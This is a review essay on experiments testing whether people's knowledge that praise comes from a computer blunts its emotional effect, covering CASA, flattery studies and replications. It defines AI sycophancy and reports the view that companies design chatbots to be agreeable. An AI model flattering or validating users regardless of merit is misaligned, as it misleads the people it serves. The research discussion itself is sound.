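# Does Knowing That Praise Comes from a Machine Blunt Its Emotional Effect?

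## How to test whether knowing the source changes the effect of praise

Part of the appeal of praise seems to lie in who gives it. When a teacher compliments an essay, the student learns that the essay is good and that someone whose opinion matters liked it. A computer program can produce the same sentence without anyone having liked the essay. Users know this, yet they have reported pleasure at praise from programs since at least 1997, when Fogg and Nass ran an experiment on computers that flatter their users. Psychologists and communication researchers have been trying to find out how much this knowledge weakens the effect of praise, and the answer depends a good deal on how they set up the test.

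Flattery is praise given regardless of merit. In studies of offices and shops, the word usually also implies a motive, such as getting a promotion or a sale. A program may have no motive of its own, though the company that built it may. Validation means telling a person that their feelings, views or actions make sense or are right. A chatbot that tells a user she was right to leave her cousin's wedding early has validated her without praising her. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it tends to flatter, agree with or validate users even when they are wrong.

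After praising someone, an experimenter can measure three things: how the person feels at that moment (happier, say, or better understood), whether the source seemed likeable, competent or sincere, and how the praise changes what the person goes on to believe, intend or do. Studies often collect all three on one questionnaire, but the results can differ. A shopper may think a shop assistant's compliment ridiculous, enjoy it anyway, and still not buy the coat. Each result should therefore be reported separately, rather than combined into a verdict that machine praise "works" or "fails".

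### Politeness to a computer

The main theoretical reason to expect that knowing the source makes little difference is the claim that people apply social rules to computers even while knowing that they are machines. This claim is known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass built the case for it in *The Media Equation* (1996) by taking published findings about how people treat one another, replacing one of the people with a computer, and running the experiments again.

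Their best-known result concerns politeness. People who ask about their own performance get kinder answers than a third party who asks the same question about them. To test whether people are as polite to computers, the experimenters sat 22 participants, one at a time, at a text-only computer. It presented twenty facts about American life, tested them, marked the test, and displayed a message saying it had done a great job as a tutor. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a different computer across the room. Those who used the same computer gave more favourable ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite and the others were being frank. In their journal report, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) describe thirty participants, including a third group that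 answered on paper, and a repeat with voice-based computers that gave the same result.

When the experimenters explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having softened an answer for a computer's sake. The participants used computers daily, and many wrote programs. Reeves and Nass also asked whether they had been polite for the programmer's sake, and none had thought of the programmer. Those who used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both, so a wish to spare that person's feelings should have softened their answers on either machine.

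Nass and Moon (2000) called the process "mindlessness", following the psychologist Ellen Langer. The computer uses language, takes turns and fills a role that a human normally fills, such as tutor. These cues trigger social habits, and people respond before they think about what the computer is. Nass and Moon distinguish this from anthropomorphism, the mistaken belief that the machine has human qualities. The participants knew that it had no such qualities but did not use that knowledge when they responded.

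If Reeves and Nass are right, telling users that they are talking to a machine, in the hope of protecting them, should blunt their social response only for a while. Reeves and Nass allowed that people can think their way out of such a response, much as a frightened cinema-goer can repeat that it is only a movie. But they held that doing so takes effort, tends to fail when people are tired or busy, and is hard to keep up.

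The politeness experiment shows that people carry a social habit over to machines, but not whether the habit is as strong as it would be toward a person, because both groups knew they were dealing with a computer and nobody dealt with a human tutor. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 people and did not reproduce the result. Both groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7, whereas the original participants gave it 5.6 when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s even experienced users mostly wrote documents and e-mails, so a computer that commented on their performance was strange. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines.

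Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but still expects CASA to hold for language models, because they are newer and provide richer social cues than desktop computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the classic experiments typically involved one session with a machine that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to their users over time. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another revision of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate habits for machines. On that view, long-time users might discount a chatbot's compliments as automatically as new users warm to them.

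### Flattery that people see through

Compliments from other people that the recipient knows to be insincere provide a human baseline. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published the standard experiments in 2010. They showed participants a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their sense of fashion. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly saw it as flattery meant to sell clothes.

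Chan and Sengupta expected people to hold two attitudes at once. The explicit attitude is what someone reports after thinking about the message and discounting it as a sales pitch. The implicit attitude is the automatic favourable reaction that comes first. To capture that first reaction, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question and let others take as long as they liked. According to HKUST (2010), the hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably.

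They then tested which attitude governed behaviour. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose at once, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who came back three days later to choose. The researchers expected the considered objection to be harder to recall after the delay, while the warm reaction would persist. Scientific American reports that the automatic attitude also better predicted how likely people said they were to buy from the store and join its club. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes a version with 55 students and a fictional store, also with a second round of questions after three days.

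In a further experiment, participants received bad news about the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. This lowered their considered opinion of the store but not their automatic one. The automatic reaction was weaker when participants had written about a good quality of their own before seeing the leaflet, and stronger when they had written about something they wanted to change in themselves. Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves, and that it is less effective on someone who has just satisfied that want.

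So people can recognise flattery, think less of the flatterer, and still come to favour the flatterer's store. A researcher who had asked only for considered opinions on the day would have concluded that recognising the flattery removed its effect. But the study compared hurried with unhurried answers and early with late choices, so it shows that some of the effect survives recognition without measuring how much is lost. The readers' knowledge also differed from a chatbot user's. They knew that a store wanted their money, and people can resent that motive. Someone who knows that there is no admirer has less to resent and perhaps less to enjoy.

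### Separating the author from the label

If people feel better after a human's compliment than after a chatbot's, the human may have written a better compliment, or the recipients may have cared that it came from a human. Comparing only truthfully labelled messages cannot separate these explanations. Researchers therefore vary the actual source (who or what wrote the message) independently of the labelled source (who or what the recipient is told wrote it). This creates four groups, and the experimenters deliberately mislabel the source in two of them.

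The following averages are invented. They stand for how good a message made people feel, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| An AI wrote it | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The effect of authorship is the difference between the row averages. AI-written messages average (5.8 + 5.0) ÷ 2 = 5.4 and human-written ones (5.2 + 4.8) ÷ 2 = 5.0, so the AI's wording raises the score by 0.4 points. The effect of the label is the difference between the column averages, which is 4.9 (AI label) − 5.5 (human label) = −0.6. The interaction is the difference in the label's effect between the two kinds of message. The AI label lowers the score by 0.8 points for AI-written messages and by 0.4 for human-written ones, so the interaction is −0.8 − (−0.4) = −0.4.

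Comparing only the correctly labelled groups would have shown a difference of −0.2 (5.0 for AI praise and 5.2 for human praise). That difference combines a 0.4 gain from AI authorship with a 0.6 loss from the AI label. A researcher who saw only these two groups might conclude that people hardly care whether praise comes from a machine. In these numbers they care quite a lot, but the AI's better writing partly offsets the effect of the label.

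Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran an experiment like this. They measured closeness to a new acquaintance, which is closely related to feeling praised or validated. University students exchanged personal questions and answers in text for about fifteen minutes. Either human volunteers or a language model had written the partner's answers beforehand, and the researchers told each student that the partner was a human or an AI. When students were told that the partner was human, AI-written answers produced more closeness than human-written ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Labeling the partner as an AI reduced closeness but did not eliminate it.

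Students who thought they were dealing with an AI also wrote shorter replies, which Kleinert and colleagues interpreted as lower motivation. The partner's answers had been written in advance, so the shorter replies could not affect them. In a live chat, people who believe they are talking to a machine may write less, get less in return, and feel less as a result. The label would then change the messages as well as how people read them.

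### Effect sizes and results that find nothing

Whether a drop of 0.6 points is large depends on how much individual ratings vary. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 1.2 points, the label effect is −0.6 ÷ 1.2, or d = −0.5. The average person in the human-label group would then give a higher rating than about 69 per cent of the AI-label group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

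Any one sample gives only an estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how far off it might be. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. With 50 people in each of the four cells above, the interval for the label effect runs from about −0.93 to −0.27 points. It excludes zero, so researchers would call the effect statistically significant. The interaction is a difference between two differences, which doubles the margin of error, so the interval for −0.4 runs from about −1.07 to 0.27 and includes zero. In this sample, the label lowered scores for the AI-written messages twice as much as for the human-written ones, but the experimenter could not say that it does so in general.

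When a result is not significant, its confidence interval includes zero, but it also includes other values. The group sizes in Heyselaar's replication, 74 and 58, give a rough interval of −0.37 to 0.31 around the result of d = −0.03, where positive values mean politeness. The original experiment's figures convert to a d of about 1.6. The replication therefore rules out anything like the original effect, but its data are consistent with a small amount of politeness, say d = 0.2. Heyselaar had planned for 128 people because that many give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.5. An equal chance of detecting a d of 0.2 would require nearly 800 people.

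To support the claim that a difference is close to zero, researchers need a narrow interval around zero or a statistic such as the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) used both in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*. They pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

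People judged the agents less likeable (−0.35, interval −0.54 to −0.16) and less competent (−0.46, interval −0.61 to −0.30). How pleasant people felt did not differ significantly (−0.23, interval −0.57 to 0.12), but the interval was wide and the data fitted "no effect" only about two and a half times as well as "some effect", which is too little evidence to conclude that the feelings were equal. For "social alignment", a category that includes taking the partner's advice, the difference was −0.004 (interval −0.10 to 0.09), and the data fitted "no effect" about 19 times as well as "some effect".

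People rated the agents lower but aligned with them about as readily, and it is unclear whether they enjoyed the encounter less. This is a reason not to infer a source's influence from its ratings, although alignment also includes matching a partner's movements and keeping a certain distance. The pooled studies were not specifically about praise, and none that used generative AI met the inclusion criteria. The figures describe responses to scripted programs, robots and agents controlled by hidden humans.

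### What the experiments compare

Many experiments compare a message people believe came from a human with one they believe came from AI. Yin and colleagues (2024) did this with messages that make people feel heard. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) did it with an interviewer, and people worked harder on the impression they made when they believed the interviewer was human. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used a text-based conversation to challenge the idea that people treat computers and people alike.

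Telling one group that a human wrote their praise and another that an AI did gives the sharpest contrast in belief, but the two labels differ in more than one way. The first group has a person who might care about them, while the second group's reaction may reflect their existing view of AI, which may be dislike. Either could cause a gap between the groups. The test also differs from ordinary use, since people who open a chatbot seldom start out believing that a human is typing.

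Lawmakers and designers usually have to decide whether to remind users who already know that a chatbot is AI. An experiment to test this would tell all participants that the chatbot is AI and remind only half of them. The reminder adds no information, so it can work only by bringing the fact to mind at the right moment. It also leaves the chatbot's warm tone and attentive questions unchanged. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* makes the same point about AI disclosure in health communication, where the social cues remain but people may interpret them differently. A reminder will probably have a smaller effect than changing the label from "human" to "AI", so a study needs more participants to detect it, and a null result from a small study is very weak evidence that reminders have no effect. A large label effect in an experiment like Kleinert and colleagues'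 is poor evidence that reminders work.

In other experiments, every participant knows that a computer is responding, and some get a compliment while others get a neutral reply. Fogg and Nass's 1997 experiment included a comparison of this kind. Such a comparison can show that praise from a known machine has an effect, but not how much that knowledge weakens the effect, because every participant has it. Suppose a known machine's compliment lifts people's mood by half a point over a neutral reply, and the same compliment from a person would have lifted it by a full point. Knowing that the praise comes from a machine would then halve its effect, but an experiment that compared only praise with no praise would detect just the half-point lift.

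## The 1997 experiment on computers that flatter, and attempts to repeat it

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono later reused the procedure at Hiroshima University and describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions until the computer made a guess. After a wrong guess, the player typed in a new question to help the program do better next time. The computer's compliments were about these questions.

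One group of players got only generic feedback, and two groups got compliments. The experimenters told the "sincere praise" group that the compliments were based on what the players had typed, and told the "flattery" group that the compliments were not. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a popular book about this line of research, Nass and Yen recall telling participants that the flattering computer had no evaluation algorithms.

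Everyone then filled in a questionnaire. In the items that Miura and Nittono later borrowed, players rated how capable and important they had felt during the game, how satisfied they were with their performance, whether they had done better than other participants, and how insightful, intelligent and useful the computer was. Flattered players reported a better mood than the generic-feedback group and rated their own performance higher, though this does not mean that they wrote better questions. They also thought more highly of the interaction and the computer. The sincere-praise group answered much as the flattered group did. According to Nass and Yen, players considered the flattering computer as smart as the one they believed to be accurate.

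All 41 players knew they were dealing with a machine. The flattered players also knew that the praise had nothing to do with their work, so they could not enjoy it as accurate feedback, but it still worked better than a generic reply. This is the experiment's most surprising result. It concerns knowing what the praise was based on rather than where it came from, since the source was the same for everyone.

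### The missing human flatterer

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from people. Their evidence about flattery from people came from earlier psychological research, so they could compare the direction of the effects but not their size.

In the human studies that Miura and Nittono review, flattery improves people's mood even when they know it is false, and it makes them like the flatterer and rate the flatterer's performance more highly. Fogg and Nass found the same pattern with computers. Nass and Yen use this result to urge readers to praise other people even when unsure that the praise is accurate. In doing so, they assume the likeness between computers and people that the experiment was supposed to test.

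The sample is also too small to support the claim that flattery and sincere praise worked equally well. If the 41 players were split evenly, each group had about 14 people. Even if two groups of that size have identical averages, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 0.8 standard deviations. Learning that the praise was baseless could therefore have removed a good part of its effect without the experiment detecting it. The experiment may also have overestimated the gap between flattery and generic feedback. In groups this small, only an observed difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more is statistically significant, and significant estimates from such small groups tend to be too large.

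Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004), in *Experience as a moderator of the media equation*, repeated the animal game and compared players by their experience with computers. According to Johnson and Gardner's (2005) summary in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, flattery improved experienced players' mood and their opinion of the computer's performance, but did not do so for inexperienced players. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected experienced people to be less susceptible, since they should know best that a computer is only a tool. Experienced players also tended to think that the computer was telling the truth, which gave them an ordinary reason to be pleased. Miura and Nittono add that the flattery did not make these players like the computer any more.

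Experience had a less clear effect in Johnson and Gardner's later study of teamwork. Across all 60 students, they found no significant differences. The 28 most experienced students took less of the computer's advice when it was on their team, whereas Nass and colleagues had found that people took more. This pattern appeared only when Johnson and Gardner analyzed those students separately, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

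There is some evidence that a computer's praise can affect actual performance, at least in children. Chiasson (2004), in a thesis on children and computers, describes an experiment by Campanella Bracken in which children aged eight to ten read a story on a computer and answered questions about it. Some got praise between questions and others got neutral feedback. The praised children liked the computer more, thought better of their own abilities, and remembered more in later tests.

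### Flattery and favours in Hiroshima

Miura and Nittono wanted to know whether flattery makes people more willing to do what a computer asks. People tend to return favours, even to computers. Fogg and Nass (1997) had found in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. If a compliment counts as a favour, people should cooperate more with a flattering computer than with a silent one.

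In the first experiment, 72 students answered 25 two-option trivia questions in a quiz adapted from Lee's 2008 work on flattery. On 18 questions, the computer said whether the answer was right and added a compliment, a criticism or nothing. The compliments came whether or not the answer was right, so a student who got one wrong might read that the mistake was surprising for someone like them. On the remaining seven, the computer suggested that the option the student had not chosen was correct and let them choose again. At the end, it asked the student to write as many new quiz questions as they liked.

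The compliments did not help and may have done some harm. They had no reliable effect on mood, and students rated the flattering and silent computers equally friendly on average (4.03 out of 7). The flattering computer scored lower than the silent one on traits such as responsibility and prudence (3.52 against 4.11). Flattered students changed their answer after an average of 1.21 of the seven suggestions, compared with 2.08 among students who got no comments, though that gap could be chance. The two groups wrote almost the same number of quiz questions. Some flattered students said the feedback was hard to believe or made them angry, and Miura and Nittono suspect they took it for sarcasm.

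Exaggeration and honorific language can make praise sound sarcastic in Japanese, so the researchers wrote plainer compliments for the second experiment. They also switched to Fogg and Nass's animal game. They told 60 new students that they were helping to test and train an AI that still guessed badly, and that its comments were random. The AI guessed about one animal in 24 correctly. Ten of every twelve comments were positive in the flattering version, such as one saying the student was rather good at writing questions, and ten were negative in the critical version. Afterwards the students entered data about three mammals, and the computer asked how many more they were willing to do.

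The group averages were as follows.

| | Flattering | Critical | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness (3 to 12) | 8.59 | 7.31 | 7.25 |
| Positive mood (3 to 12) | 6.82 | 6.31 | 5.95 |
| Computer's friendliness (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 3.69 | 4.58 |
| Computer's performance (1 to 10) | 3.43 | 3.82 | 4.31 |
| Further mammals offered | 4.65 | 5.38 | 3.55 |

Only the differences in calmness and friendliness were statistically significant. Flattered students felt much calmer than the others, with a d of about 1.2 compared with students who got no comments. They found the computer no friendlier than the students who got no comments did, but criticism made it seem less friendly. The evidence for a calming effect comes from this experiment alone, since no similar effect appeared in the quiz.

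These results contradict Fogg and Nass less than they seem to. Flattered students reported a more positive mood than students who got no comments (d = 0.55), but the interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.2, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. The results differ more clearly from Fogg and Nass's on the computer's performance, which flattered students rated lower than any other group did, though again not significantly.

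The researchers in this experiment had told everyone that the comments were random, but when they later asked how far the comments had reflected performance, the flattered students gave an average of 4.71 on a ten-point scale. Many of them apparently half believed the compliments. Fogg and Nass's flattered players may have done the same, in which case their good mood would be weaker evidence that people enjoy praise they know to be empty.

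Miura and Nittono excluded ten of the 60 students because their answers lay more than three standard deviations from the average. The published averages fit groups of 17 flattered students, 13 criticised students and 20 who got no comments. If each group started with 20 students, the exclusions removed three flattered students, seven criticised students and none from the group without comments. Removing the strongest reactions from only two of the groups could have changed the comparison in either direction.

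Miura and Nittono concluded that a computer's messages can affect how users feel, but perhaps not strongly enough to change what they do. The offers of further help are consistent with this but do not establish it. Flattered students offered about one more mammal than students who got no comments (d = 0.3), with an interval from about −0.3 to 1.0, which includes effects large enough to interest a software company. Still, students offered the most help to the computer that had criticised them, which would be surprising if people repaid compliments with favours.

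### The same script from a "person" or a "computer"

In a study of 130 students published in 2003, Shechtman and Horowitz told some participants that a person was at the other end, which the researchers in these other experiments had not done. Each student imagined being stranded in the desert after a plane crash, ranked twelve salvaged items by their value for survival, and discussed the ranking over a text link. Half believed they were talking to a computer program, and half believed they were talking to another student in the room next door. In both cases a program picked the replies from the same script, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they had been told.

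Students who believed their partner was a person wrote longer comments than those who believed it was a computer (34.9 words versus 27.9) and spent more time on each (89 seconds versus 72). The comments differed more in content than in length or time. Two coders, who did not know what each student had been told, counted remarks that concerned the relationship with the partner: compliments, agreement, personal disclosures, advice, deferential questions, sarcasm and annoyance. Students made an average of 11.9 such remarks to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed computer.

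Some replies were bossy and others deferential, and this too mattered mainly when students thought that a person had written them. Assertive students made nearly three hostile remarks on average to a bossy partner they believed was a person, but only a quarter as many when they believed the same lines came from a computer. Yet students rated the two partners as equally expert, so a questionnaire on expertise alone would have missed this difference in behavior.

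This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that people treat computers as they treat people, but it is compatible with a weaker version, since students did make a few social remarks to the computer. It is only indirect evidence about the effect of praise, because the students were free to compliment their partner but the script did not compliment them.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, tested something closer to praise, a judgement from the partner. Forty psychology students did a mock job interview over an audio link. A recorded male voice asked them ten questions, distorted so that it could pass for either a person on a poor internet connection or a speech program. Half the students believed that the interviewer was human and half that it was an artificially intelligent computer. At the end, the interviewer told them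 whether they had got the job, which the researchers had decided in advance.

A hidden camera recorded the students' faces. Those with a "human" interviewer smiled during more of their answers (13 per cent against 8) and were more likely to keep talking to fill a silence (47 per cent against 28). The feelings students reported did not depend on the label. Being accepted made them more excited, curious and enthusiastic. On a seven-point scale, excitement rose by 0.9 points when the "human" accepted them and by 0.7 when the "computer" did. Acceptance also made the interviewer seem more likeable and more expert, and the label made no significant difference to these ratings either.

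Students seemed to find acceptance from a machine about as pleasant as acceptance from a person, but only ten students received each kind. With groups that small, the true difference in feeling could be nearly a full standard deviation larger or smaller than the observed one. Aharoni and Fridlund also warn that their study had little power to detect differences in how students rated the interviewer.

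The label was also weaker than it looks, because students who were told the interviewer was human tended to doubt it. When asked whether the interviewer was what the researchers had said, on a scale from 0 (disbelief) to 1 (belief), they averaged 0.35, while students in the computer group averaged 0.90. Aharoni and Fridlund reply that students who doubted the interviewer was human would not have smiled at him more than at the computer. But a student may smile in case somebody is there, and needs less belief to do that than to feel pleased at being chosen by a person.

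Aharoni and Fridlund interpret the smiles as messages to the interviewer, like the faces people make while talking on the telephone, rather than as signs of happiness. If they are right, their study and Shechtman and Horowitz's both show that people put more effort into communicating with a partner they believe is human, but neither shows whether they get more pleasure from the exchange.

### The politeness experiment thirty years later

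Heyselaar tried to repeat the politeness experiment in 2023 and did not get the original result, which raises the possibility that results like Fogg and Nass's were specific to the 1990s. Reeves and Nass had said that age and experience should make no difference. In their view, the human brain evolved when only living things behaved socially, and thirty years is far too short for it to adapt to computers. If a response to desktop computers has disappeared within a generation, that counts against this part of their theory, whatever the reason for the change.

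The repeat followed the original script closely, including telling every participant that they had got eight of twelve questions right. In the original, answers were more uniform on the same computer than on a different one, with spreads of 2.0 and 2.5. The repeat did not reproduce this difference either, with spreads of 2.2 and 2.1.

To support her explanation that the original effect came from novelty, Heyselaar cites earlier studies in which people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005, the voice assistant Alexa, and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. The pattern is suggestive, but it is easy to decide after seeing the results which machines were still new, and a chatbot was not obviously old technology in 2003. Better evidence comes from a study she cites in which people talked to the same chatbot over three weeks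 and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation.

*One size fits all* reports a related failure with robots. People did not show robots the same consideration they show other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots, and the paper raises the question of whether robots still count as an emerging technology. Johnson and colleagues' finding that experienced computer users responded more to flattery seems to suggest the opposite. The two findings can be reconciled if the response depends on familiarity with machines that behave socially, since someone in 2004 could have used computers for years and rarely encountered one that gave compliments.

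If Heyselaar is right, people who use chatbots every day should gradually stop responding to them as social partners, and she expects some applications that depend on this response may stop working within a generation. Her experiment cannot show whether this is happening, because she tested only an old kind of machine with a script that deliberately avoided the social cues chatbots provide. The computer called itself "this computer", never used the participant's name and expressed no emotion.

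Findings about politeness toward computers may also be a poor guide to the effects of flattery. People soften criticism to spare someone's feelings, and they may well stop once they are used to the idea that a computer has none. But Chan and Sengupta attributed the appeal of flattery to people's wish to think well of themselves, which need not fade as computers become familiar. Heyselaar calls for direct repeats of the other classic experiments. Repeating the flattery experiment with the sample size she planned for each group would take 192 people, 64 in each of three groups, compared with 41 in the original.

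## Taking a computer's praise at face value or with suspicion

People who get a compliment often wonder why. The person who gave it may admire their work, want a favour, or have expected so little of them that an ordinary result was a surprise. How the compliment feels depends partly on which explanation they settle on. A computer has no private opinion of them, so they have less to wonder about and may find its praise easier to enjoy. But they may also dismiss it more readily, since a program can compliment everyone.

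### When praise implies a low opinion

Praise from people can hurt. Henderlong and Lepper's *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* describes a 1986 experiment by Meyer, Mittag and Engler in which two adult volunteers played learners and two of the experimenters' accomplices played teachers. The learners first took a test so that the teachers would have some idea of their ability. Both then worked on a task that drew on the same ability and were told that their solutions were correct. The teachers told one learner that they were very pleased with the work and made no further comment to the other.

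The praised learners typically concluded that they had done badly on the first test and felt bad, while those who got no praise typically concluded that they had done well and felt good. They probably reasoned that the teachers had seen the test results and would celebrate a correct solution only if those results had made them doubt that the learner could produce one.

Criticism can have the opposite effect, because a teacher who is annoyed by a failure seems to have expected better. Psychologists call this the paradoxical effect of praise and blame, and Kaspar and Stelz (2013) review several explanations for it in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*. In the best-tested one, people assume that teachers praise effort and that less able students need more effort to get the same result. If only one of two students with the same result is praised, people infer that this student tried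 harder and is therefore less able. Hofer proposed a simpler explanation in 1985, after finding the effect even among readers who knew that both students had worked equally hard. In this explanation, teachers praise results that exceed their expectations, so praise reveals that those expectations were low.

Either way, the recipient has to consider what the evaluator is thinking. The conditions that Kaspar and Stelz list are consistent with this. The effect requires an evaluator who knows the person's ability, and it is stronger when researchers ask people to consider what the teacher might be thinking. Children under about nine do not show it. Among people who are old enough, an average of 64 per cent do, though the figure varies a good deal between studies.

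The effect also depends on the kind of motive people have in mind. *Paradoxe Auswirkungen von Lob und Tadel* (Binser and Foersterling, 2004) found it weaker among people who thought the teacher's praise and blame had to do with whether the teacher liked the student. It was also weaker among people who had just looked at a picture of a social scene than among those who had looked at a picture about achievement. A compliment from someone who likes us need not reflect our ability.

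Henderlong and Lepper doubt that the experiment resembles ordinary life. Two students seldom perform identically and then get different feedback in front of each other, and praise might not imply low ability if there were nobody to compare with. Kaspar and Stelz, however, cite some evidence from real teaching: over twelve lessons, students whose teachers did not praise their answers to memory questions came to think better of their own memories, unlike students whose teachers praised the same answers.

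### The same feedback from a computer

Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated the Meyer experiment with computers as the evaluators. A simple text program praised or criticised people's work on easy or hard tasks, and Mishra measured their motivation and how able they thought they were. If people fully apply social rules to computers, they should have taken praise for succeeding at an easy task as a slight and criticism for failing at a hard one as a sign of respect.

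They did neither, and preferred praise whatever the task. In a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra recalls that they responded well even to praise for trivial accomplishments. Mishra's explanation is that they took the computer's feedback at "face value" and did not ask what the evaluator must think of them to say such a thing.

This supports part of the claim that computers are social actors. Participants responded to praise and blame from a machine, as the theory predicts, but they did not go on to reason about it in the more elaborate way people reason about one another. This roughly fits Nass and Moon's argument that social responses to computers are habits, since people can be pleased by kind words out of habit but have to think to work out what a teacher concluded from a test.

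Knowing that the source is a machine could also make some praise more pleasant. Suppose a retired accountant adds up a restaurant bill correctly and her son congratulates her. She may wonder whether he thinks she is losing her touch. If a budgeting app displays the same message, she has no reason to worry about a low opinion behind it. But she also misses the pleasure of her son's approval, so which she prefers will depend on the occasion. The app's advantage should be greatest where praise from a person might seem condescending. Criticism should work the other way, because a coach's irritation can imply a high opinion of the player's ability and a program's error message can't.

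Mishra's experiment would be stronger evidence for this if it had included a group with human evaluators. Instead, it compares people evaluated by computers with the published results of a study done twenty years earlier. The paradoxical effect varies so much between studies, even when all the evaluators are human, that its absence from one new sample may have had little to do with computers.

The result may also have a simpler explanation. The effect requires an evaluator who knows the person's ability. Participants may have assumed that a basic program could not connect their earlier performance with its later comments, in which case they had no reason to read anything into the praise. They might also have taken praise at face value from a stranger who arrived after the test. Current chatbots can refer back to what a user wrote an hour ago, so a user who thinks that a chatbot has formed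 an estimate of her ability could feel patronised by its praise. Mishra's program was too simple to test this.

Taking a computer's praise at face value also overlooks the people who built the machine. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra argues that companies deliberately design current chatbots to be agreeable, and that they have a reason to do so because people like praise.

### A flattering computer that people like and doubt

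Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, found that people can be suspicious of a flattering computer when they have attention to spare. In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, Lee (2010) tested whether people respond socially to machines because they see human qualities in them (anthropomorphism) or out of the mindless habit that Nass and Moon had described.

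The two explanations make different predictions about flattery. If anthropomorphism is responsible, compliments should have more effect when the computer has a human-like face or voice. If mindlessness is responsible, compliments should work best on people who are not thinking hard, either out of habit or because they are distracted. Lee compared flattering with generic comments and recorded whether people accepted the answers the computer suggested. A questionnaire measured "rationality", the tendency to think analytically.

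In the first experiment, participants who saw human-like cartoon characters on the screen rated the computer more highly overall, but the characters also lowered the self-confidence of the less analytical participants. Lee interprets this as social facilitation, the change in people's behaviour when others are present. It suggests these participants reacted to the characters somewhat as they would to an audience.

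Flattery made the less analytical participants, but not the more analytical ones, less likely to accept the computer's suggestions. This fits poorly with the mindlessness explanation, under which the least analytical people should be the easiest to win over.

*The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), another of Lee's experiments, used voices instead of cartoons. Participants played a trivia game with a computer that spoke in either a synthetic voice or recorded human speech and gave either flattering or generic feedback. The human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery, which counts against anthropomorphism as the explanation for them. Only participants who were less analytical or relied more on intuition rated the computer higher and agreed more with its suggestions when it used the human voice. A humanlike voice may therefore help a chatbot persuade some users without making its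 compliments more effective.

In the second experiment of *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than the one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. These negative effects disappeared among participants who had to do a second task at the same time.

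The result for busy participants supports a limited version of the mindlessness explanation. As Reeves and Nass would have predicted, Lee's participants doubted the flatterer only when they had attention to spare, much as Chan and Sengupta's hurried shoppers were more charitable to the flattering store. But mindlessness explains the liking less well, because participants who were attentive enough to doubt the computer's claims still found it more attractive.

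The busy participants may not have noticed the compliments. Someone occupied with another task could miss that the computer had called a mediocre answer brilliant, and so have nothing to be suspicious of. In that case, distraction would have removed the suspicion by hiding the flattery rather than by making people accept it.

Rejecting a flatterer's answers doesn't always show distrust. A player who has just been told that she is unusually knowledgeable has a reason to stick with her own answer. This could also explain why the flattered students in Miura and Nittono's quiz seemed less willing to change their answers. Participants in Lee's second experiment did report suspicion, so distrust was probably part of the reason there. It is harder to say what the less analytical participants in Lee's first experiment were thinking.

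The suspicion may have been about the program's accuracy rather than its motives. A careful player who saw it praise a wrong answer might conclude that its own trivia answers were unreliable too. Henderlong and Lepper make a related point about praise from people, which recipients might dismiss because the person giving it had no way of knowing how hard they had worked. They also report that adults have trouble detecting insincere flattery aimed at themselves. If so, the quiz may have made flattery unusually easy to detect, because each question had a right answer. A chatbot's praise for a poem or a decision to change jobs is much harder to check.

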